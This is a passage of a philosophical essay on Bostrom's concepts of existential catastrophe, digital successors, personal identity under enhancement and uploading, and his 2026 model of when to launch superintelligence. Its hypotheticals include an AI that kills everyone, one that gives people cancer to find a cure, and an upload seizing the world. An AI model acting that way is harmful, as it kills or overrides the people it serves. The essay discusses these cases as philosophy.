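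The 2013 example of unconscious machines seems to suggest the opposite, because they replace us and Bostrom still doesn't class the result as extinction. But he defines human extinction as happening before technological maturity, and he may be imagining that we reach maturity first and die out afterwards, so the example isn't conclusive.

If the AI's civilization is worthless, it makes little difference whether the outcome is called extinction or flawed realization, since both are existential catastrophes. The label matters much more if the AI is conscious and flourishing, because on the literal reading, no existential catastrophe has then occurred, as in Torres's earlier story of the uploaded extremist.

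Bostrom could avoid this verdict by requiring successors to descend from us, as he seems to assume elsewhere, but an AI might meet that condition. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed us could be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what we had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother but still had descendants, both good and bad. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* replies that an AI designed purely as a tool would be unlikely to have the qualities they hope for. It might, for instance, give everyone cancer to find a cure faster. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that destroyed us would flourish, but it doesn't settle whether one that did would count as humanity's survival.

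A better condition might come from Robert Adams's idea of humanity as a shared project. An AI that killed everyone taking part in the project would have a poor claim to have inherited it, even if it preserved our libraries.

Bostrom could also accept the literal verdict and still condemn the massacre. He writes that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe, and argues that if a small genocide is wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process in which people suffer and die, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows. A flourishing AI might make up for some of what is bad about Being Extinct, but it would not help the people who died.

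Whether happy machines could fully make up for the lost future depends on what was valuable about humanity. Some philosophers think humanity's existence has a value of its own, beyond the welfare of future lives. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against such views. If he is right, happy machines could in principle replace the lost future completely.

Building a dangerous AI would still pose an existential risk, even if the outcome turned out not to be an existential catastrophe, because nobody could know in advance that the AI would be conscious and flourish.

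The table applies the 2013 definitions to this case and four others. Verdicts marked "inferred" follow from Bostrom's definitions or figures, but he doesn't state them.

| Case | Does humanity survive? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement until we are a new species | Yes (inferred) | Not necessarily; it depends on what we become (Bostrom) |
| Everyone voluntarily uploads | Yes (inferred) | No, if the uploads are conscious and realize much of the possible value (inferred) |
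| Unconscious machines replace us | Yes, on a literal reading (inferred) | Yes, a flawed realization (Bostrom) |
| A conscious, flourishing AI kills everyone | Yes, on a literal reading, though the 2002 bang suggests otherwise (inferred) | No, on a literal reading, despite the massacre (inferred) |
| A permanent ban on enhancement | Yes (inferred) | Possibly (Bostrom); certainly if it also prevents technological maturity (inferred) |

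### Bostrom's later work on digital minds

Since 2020 Bostrom has written about digital minds mainly as beings who would live alongside us. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that biological minds are a small part of the space of possible minds. Some digital minds might have far stronger claims to resources than any human. They could be mass-produced in huge numbers, each needing very little, or a single one might have a higher moral status than a human or benefit more from the same resources. Mathers (2022), in *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, uses the term "super-beneficiaries" for minds that are much better than ours at turning resources into well-being.

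Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, while respecting them naively "could be disastrous for humanity". "Humanity" here plainly excludes those minds. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a world in which digital minds took everything and flourished might be a triumph for humanity. The newer usage lets Bostrom describe a conflict of interests that the older definition hides.

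In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman consider a society that humans share with digital minds, some of which may have moral or political status. Bostrom says on his website that we will need a "modus vivendi" with them. He also told the interviewer Vikas Shah that a utopia could not include a massive oppressed class of digital beings and should be "good for all kinds of minds". By that standard, a future could fail because our digital successors are mistreated, not only because they harm us.

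In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that we may have reason to create a superintelligence that follows them and becomes a good cosmic citizen. He adds that it might be objectionable and unwise to care only about humans and other terrestrial beings, or to insist that our own norms prevail at all costs. A LessWrong post, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that this view rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want.

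The 2024 proposal makes our own welfare and norms less decisive in judging an AI, but it doesn't follow that the AI may replace us. To conclude that, we would have to know whether the cosmic norms permit killing one's makers. Bostrom's 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) presents as a case for cautious acceleration, instead deals with considerations for existing people, as its subtitle indicates.

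### People who welcome replacement

Other writers go much further. Torres quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who foresaw the human race being "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and cheerfully concluded that humanity was in its last century. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller made what he called a speculative argument that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives. Torres also attributes to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, the view that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that setting digital minds free will almost certainly turn out well.

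Bostrom agrees with them that digital minds could have excellent lives in enormous numbers, but he doesn't share Page's confidence that things will turn out well if we simply let digital minds be free. Free digital minds cause two of the bad outcomes he describes, one in which an upload takes over the world and another in which agents compete until nothing we value is left.

Bostrom also thinks we may be badly confused about what is valuable. If a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, we might choose one that only looked like the best, even if everyone agreed on it. He would rather we first became wiser and better coordinated without corrupting our values, and kept our options open in the meantime. Handing the world over to machines before anyone could tell whether they were conscious would close off most of those options.

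Shiller's argument about resources is weak if Bostrom's figures are right. Bostrom's second estimate implies about 10¹⁹ stars in the accessible universe, so leaving the sun and its planets to *Homo sapiens* would give up only a tiny fraction of the available resources. There is also no hurry, since Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" by the standards of such a future.

### Whose extinction, and whose survival?

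Torres argues in the 2025 article that two people can agree that preventing human extinction is important and still want opposite things. One may want to preserve *Homo sapiens*, while the other would be happy to see a superior species replace it. Torres calls many transhumanists "pro-extinctionist", arguing that our species would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans.

The warning about language is right, and Bostrom's definition is a clear example of the problem. The label fits Moravec and Shiller well, but Bostrom less well. In the 2023 article, Torres takes Bostrom's remark about a permanent bar on changing human nature to mean that failing to create a posthuman species would be a tragedy. But Bostrom wrote that losing any possibility of such a change "may" be a catastrophe.

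Torres could reply that the figure of 10⁵⁴ makes a future without digital minds look like an enormous waste. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to create digital minds, not to get rid of *Homo sapiens*. That our species would not survive alongside them is a separate prediction, and Torres gives little argument for it.

In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) is more concerned with which people survive. He imagines that an asteroid will hit Earth in six months and that a few spacecraft can carry colonists to safety. The seats would probably go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected. Humanity would have survived by Bostrom's definition, although nearly everyone had died. Højme thinks a category as broad as "Earth-originating intelligent life" hides the people left behind, especially those whose lives society already treats as not worth grieving.

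But a narrower category would hide them too, because the passengers would also be *Homo sapiens*. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer a definition based on species. Bostrom can add that it matters who is on board, since a few people who imposed their own peculiar values on the future would bring about what he calls a "shriek". But this reply concerns the survivors' values, not whether they were selected fairly. If the billionaires founded a wonderful civilization, Bostrom would not count the outcome as an existential catastrophe.

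Højme also doubts that preventing existential catastrophe is only a "rule of thumb", as Bostrom calls it, because it seems designed to outweigh every other concern. Bostrom's own arithmetic supports this doubt, since he calculates, using only the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Bostrom limits the rule to actions taken out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, but within that limit it is hard to see how the needs of people alive today could ever take priority.

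## Would the people alive today be among the survivors?

Humanity could survive in Bostrom's sense even if everyone now alive died. It has already survived the deaths of many generations, because each left descendants. But Bostrom cares about the people as well as the lineage. In *Transhumanist Values*, he imagines that something instantly and painlessly kills the six billion people then living, and that six billion new human beings take their place who are very similar to the dead but are not the same people.

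Humanity would survive the replacement unharmed, since *Homo sapiens* would continue without a gap, the population would be as large as before, and the new people would presumably live just as well. Bostrom still says we should strongly resist it on moral grounds, because six billion people would die against their will and creating others like them would not make that acceptable.

For "analogous reasons", Bostrom wants as many living people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman. He thinks adding new posthumans to the existing population would not be enough, and replacing it with them would be worse.

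The analogy is looser than he suggests. In the thought experiment, something kills people who would otherwise have lived. Leaving people out of enhancement may be unfair, but they die when they would have died anyway. Bostrom's other reasons for wide access suit this case better. Wide access would reduce inequality, express solidarity, relieve more suffering and win the project more support. It would also improve your own chances and those of the people you care about.

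He concludes that, other things being equal, the technology should come as soon as possible, because 150,000 people die every day without it. At that rate, six billion people would die in about 110 years. Ordinary mortality therefore replaces people much as the thought experiment does, but slowly and often painfully.

Earlier in the same paper, Bostrom says that we may favor future people being posthuman rather than human if their lives would be more worthwhile. This reason would hold even if none of us could become posthuman. It doesn't contradict his verdict on replacement, because deciding what sort of people to create kills nobody. But creating posthuman people and helping existing people become posthuman could compete for money. Editing embryos would benefit only people not yet born, while rejuvenation treatments would benefit adults with limited time left. Bostrom's argument about replacement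 favors the adults, but he doesn't say by how much.

### A posthuman world that arrives too late

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom considered a stronger claim. One could argue, he writes, that much of a posthuman world's desirability would depend on its including as many as possible of the people now alive. A world that arrived after nearly all of them had died would then lack much of what was desirable, making it one of his "shrieks". Cryonics, which stores the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, might save some people. Without it, or a breakthrough in life extension, even a smooth transition eighty years later would count as an existential disaster. In a note, Bostrom adds that on this view the 150,000 deaths each day are part of a disaster that may already be under way.

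Bostrom doesn't endorse the view. He says it raises "a profound axiological problem", a problem about what is valuable, and leaves that problem unresolved. His later remark that a delay of several million years would be "brief" makes sense only if we ignore who would be alive at the end of it.

There is a good reason to keep this condition out of the definition of existential risk. With it, a wonderful posthuman world that arrived in 2150 would be an existential disaster relative to the people alive in 2026 and a success relative to those alive in 2149. The disaster would also count as permanent, even though the people living in that world would have every reason to celebrate it. Leaving the condition out doesn't make the deaths any less bad, but it means they shouldn't be called an "existential catastrophe".

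### Bloggs and Haydn

Even if the technology arrives in time, people survive only if they are still themselves after using it. In his 2008 paper on becoming posthuman, Bostrom supposes that Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. Turning into Haydn might still not be good for Bloggs, because he would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills and his whole personality, and there might be no Bloggs left to enjoy the result. Bostrom doubts that Bloggs would survive even if the change were gradual.

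Becoming posthuman could be different, because a person could gain new capacities and keep most of what she already had. Bostrom thinks this is obvious for longer life, at least in the short run. If a scientist were going to switch off the aging of your cells tonight, you might worry that you would never wake up because the procedure had gone wrong, but not because it had worked. He also mentions a prisoner with one day to live whose pardon gives him forty years. The pardon multiplies his life expectancy by 14,610, and he is still the same man.

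Walter Glannon disagrees about very long lives, arguing that a future stage of your life is yours only if memories and plans connect it to the present, and that these connections could not span 200 years or so. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years. He adds that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory technology would eliminate forgetting. Glannon's argument would also imply that it is undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't plan decades ahead.

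These are good replies, but Bostrom ends by conceding that a very long healthy life could be desirable even if we did not remain the same person over several centuries. That may be true, but in that case the person who started that life would not be there at its end.

Bostrom could avoid the concession by saying that a chain of overlapping memories is enough for identity. I may remember nothing of being three, but at ten I remembered being six, and at six I remembered being three. Such a chain could link a woman of 800 to the woman she was at 30. But it could also link Bloggs to Haydn if the change were slow enough, so Bostrom would need some limit on how much a person can lose along the way.

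He comes close to supplying one when he turns to greater intelligence and richer emotions, where he finds survival less certain than with long life. He says that the case for survival is arguably strongest if:

- (a) the change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- (b) it happens gradually, over a long period;
- (c) the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- (d) she can still exercise her old capacities from time to time;
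- (e) she keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
- (f) she keeps many of her old relationships and social connections;
- (g) the change fits her life story and her conception of herself.

Bostrom doesn't require all seven conditions, and he says we should not judge technology more strictly than migration, a change of career or a religious conversion. Conditions (a), (d) and (e) rule out becoming Haydn. Condition (c), that the person chooses the change, makes it legitimate but isn't needed for survival. A man enhanced by force could complain about it afterwards, and he could do that only if he had survived.

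Bostrom's own story of becoming posthuman suggests that keeping old relationships, condition (f), could be difficult. In the early stages, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones who discuss more significant things than football. By your 170th birthday, you speak a language that expresses thoughts no unenhanced person could have. Your old friends could share those thoughts only if they had changed too. This is another argument for wide access, though Bostrom doesn't mention it. If everyone could change together, people would find it easier to keep their relationships, and with them part of their identity.

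### Is it like growing up?

Bostrom's main argument compares becoming posthuman with maturing from an infant into an adult. It takes the form of a dilemma:

1. On a generous standard of identity, you survived growing up. You would then also survive any change no more profound than that, including some that would make you posthuman.
2. On a strict standard, growing up disrupted your identity. But nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up, so disruption of that kind is no misfortune.
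3. Either way, considerations of identity give you no reason to avoid becoming posthuman.

The first half works for modest changes. A person survives growing from an infant into an adult with a very different mind, so a much better memory or a far longer life seems well within what a person can survive. But the comparison doesn't show that anyone would survive changes more profound than growing up. Bostrom could divide an enormous change into stages and compare each stage with growing up, but enough stages could turn a person into anyone or anything, including Haydn.

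The second half is weaker, because infants have so little to lose. A baby has no marriage, half-written novel or promises to keep, so a disruption that is harmless to a baby can be a disaster for an adult. If a woman of forty woke up with someone else's memories and ambitions, we would think something terrible had happened to her, however gifted the new personality was.

Growing up also fails several of Bostrom's conditions. No child chooses it, almost nobody keeps any memories of infancy, and, as he points out, we lose the ability to learn a new language without an accent. I think this shows both that his conditions are stricter than survival requires and that we tolerate losses in children that we would not accept for ourselves.

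The speed of the change also matters. Children grow up slowly enough that they and the people around them can adjust. If a comparable change took a weekend, the person could not try one step before choosing the next, and would have to consent at the start to results they could not yet understand. In 2003 Bostrom recommended careful, incremental exploration for much the same reason. He says we may not know which parts of ourselves we would be willing to give up until we are better acquainted with the options.

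### Uploading

According to Bostrom, a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. That would meet several of his conditions. But a perfect copy of someone would have these features too, so they don't settle whether the upload would be the same person.

Uploading is a harder case than other kinds of enhancement because uploads can be copied. Bostrom counts the ability to make backups as one advantage of being an upload. Suppose a clinic scans Anna's brain, destroying it, and then runs two copies of the scan. Both remember her childhood and believe that they are Anna. They are two people, so they can't both be her, and neither has a better claim. But if neither is Anna, it is strange to think that the first would have been Anna if the clinic had not switched on the second.

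In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, the philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir raises a related problem for transhumanists. They argue that we could survive uploading by appealing to a "revisionary" view of identity, on which being the same person is just a matter of certain psychological or physical patterns continuing. But Weir, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, argues that our own survival matters only if identity is something more than this, as the "intuitive" view holds. The revisionary view would therefore remove the usual reason for wanting to upload.

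Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests a reply. He writes that preserving one's identity "is not everything" and that we might be satisfied if some parts or aspects of ourselves survived and flourished. Anna may want to finish her book and watch her daughter grow up. An upload with her memories and affections could do both, and that may matter more to Anna than whether the upload is strictly her.

This is a reasonable answer for Anna, but it makes the replacement case less clear. Bostrom condemned that replacement because the newcomers, though very similar to the dead, were different people. If they also had the memories, plans and affections of the dead, then either nobody has lost anything important, because continuing patterns are all that matters, or six billion people have still died. The same disagreement applies to a future in which everyone uploads by choice. Humanity survives in Bostrom's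 sense, but the two views differ on whether everybody alive survives with it or has volunteered to be replaced.

Someone who can't decide between these views should be careful about when she uploads, because she has a great deal to lose at thirty but little if she is about to die anyway.

### A letter from your future self

Bostrom's fiction assumes that the reader could survive the change. *Letter from Utopia* is addressed to a present-day human by a posthuman who claims to be one of the reader's possible futures. In the 2005 version, the posthuman says, "If all goes well, you will one day become me." In the 2020 revision of the 2008 version, the posthuman only hopes for this, but still claims to be "a coming phase of you". The 2007 version describes the challenge as self-transformation: "To grow up." The 2020 revision drops that phrase but keeps the idea, promising that the change can be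 as gradual as growing from a baby into an adult.

The writer claims to have read all our libraries in the blink of an eye and to have feelings as far beyond ours as its thoughts are. It is hard to be sure that such a being would still be you. The letter offers some reassurance by saying that there will be no precipice to jump from and that the utopians keep some imperfections to honor the commitments they made along the way. It also tells readers to build themselves up without "crushing your cores", but it doesn't say what a core is.

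The writer also speaks for possible future selves of people now alive, for those of children not yet born, and for artificial persons whom we might create. Together they ask us to help them come into existence and to join them. These requests are the same for your own future self, who can exist only if you survive, but we could create the artificial persons and then die without joining them. The letter mentions "oldtimers who were around before", so Bostrom evidently pictures some of us in Utopia.

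In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where nobody needs to work and human nature has become "fully malleable". He writes in his description of the book that this kind of existence "might be ours in the future". But people who could reshape their own natures would have to decide repeatedly whether to keep their old desires, friends and life stories.

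Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticizes Bostrom for never exploring how anything other than humans would fare in such a world, even though any humans who lived to see it would want to change. If that is right, we learn more from the book about what would make life worth living for people like us than about how far we could change and still be ourselves.

In 2008 Bostrom said that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless the mind kept growing, but growth puts identity at risk. In the world of *Deep Utopia*, people could instead alter their capacity for boredom. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that the worry then is whether such engineered contentment would be a kind of cheating. It might let people stay more like themselves, but they would enjoy the same things forever.

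### How much risk is worth taking?

Bostrom returns to the deaths of present people in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People* (2026). He asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligent AI if we counted only the interests of people who already exist. He calls this the person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later.

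In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the AI immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

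A second model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a price, because by the paper's figure 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom's formula amounts to a rule that we should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk is falling. If safety research achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the answer is 97% again. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, we should wait a little over nine years and launch when it reaches about 19%. By then, about a fifth of the people now alive would have died.

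Bostrom adds several complications, such as giving less weight to distant years and assuming that safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study, but long waits remain unusual. He tentatively favors moving quickly until the system exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If anti-aging treatments arrived first, fewer people would die during the wait, and a longer delay could make sense.

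The 1,400 years come from rejuvenation, not uploading, so the paper mostly avoids the hardest questions about identity. But its 97% threshold depends on Glannon being wrong. If only the first 200 years of a long life were really yours, the threshold would fall to about 80%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out what follows if we give special weight to people now alive, the condition that Bostrom left open in 2002, but it doesn't say that we should. In a preface to the online version, he says that he had planned to analyze the impersonal perspective as well, but put it off to future work that "might never get done". A reply in the discussion of the paper defends the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more plausible ethics. The choice of perspective matters a great deal. From the person-affecting perspective, a 90% risk of extinction would be worth taking in the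 simple model, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140. But humanity would probably end, and with it nearly all the future lives that Bostrom's earlier work tried to protect.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65.

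One of Bostrom's footnotes shows why someone might react this strongly. He writes there that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The simple model then treats a 90% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of nine people in ten, with the rest living for 1,400 years. The average is 140 years in both cases, so both would be acceptable under the model. But the second is a massacre for the benefit of the survivors, and in 2003 Bostrom rejected mass killing even when new people would replace all the dead.

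A defender could say that if nobody knew who would die, each person's prospects would be the same in both cases, and that Bostrom is only comparing prospects. Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and people disagree about whether to launch. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. A launch would force the gamble on those who would rather have their forty years, while a ban would deny it to dying people who would take it. We can't tell from the paper's averages which group's preference should prevail, and Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.
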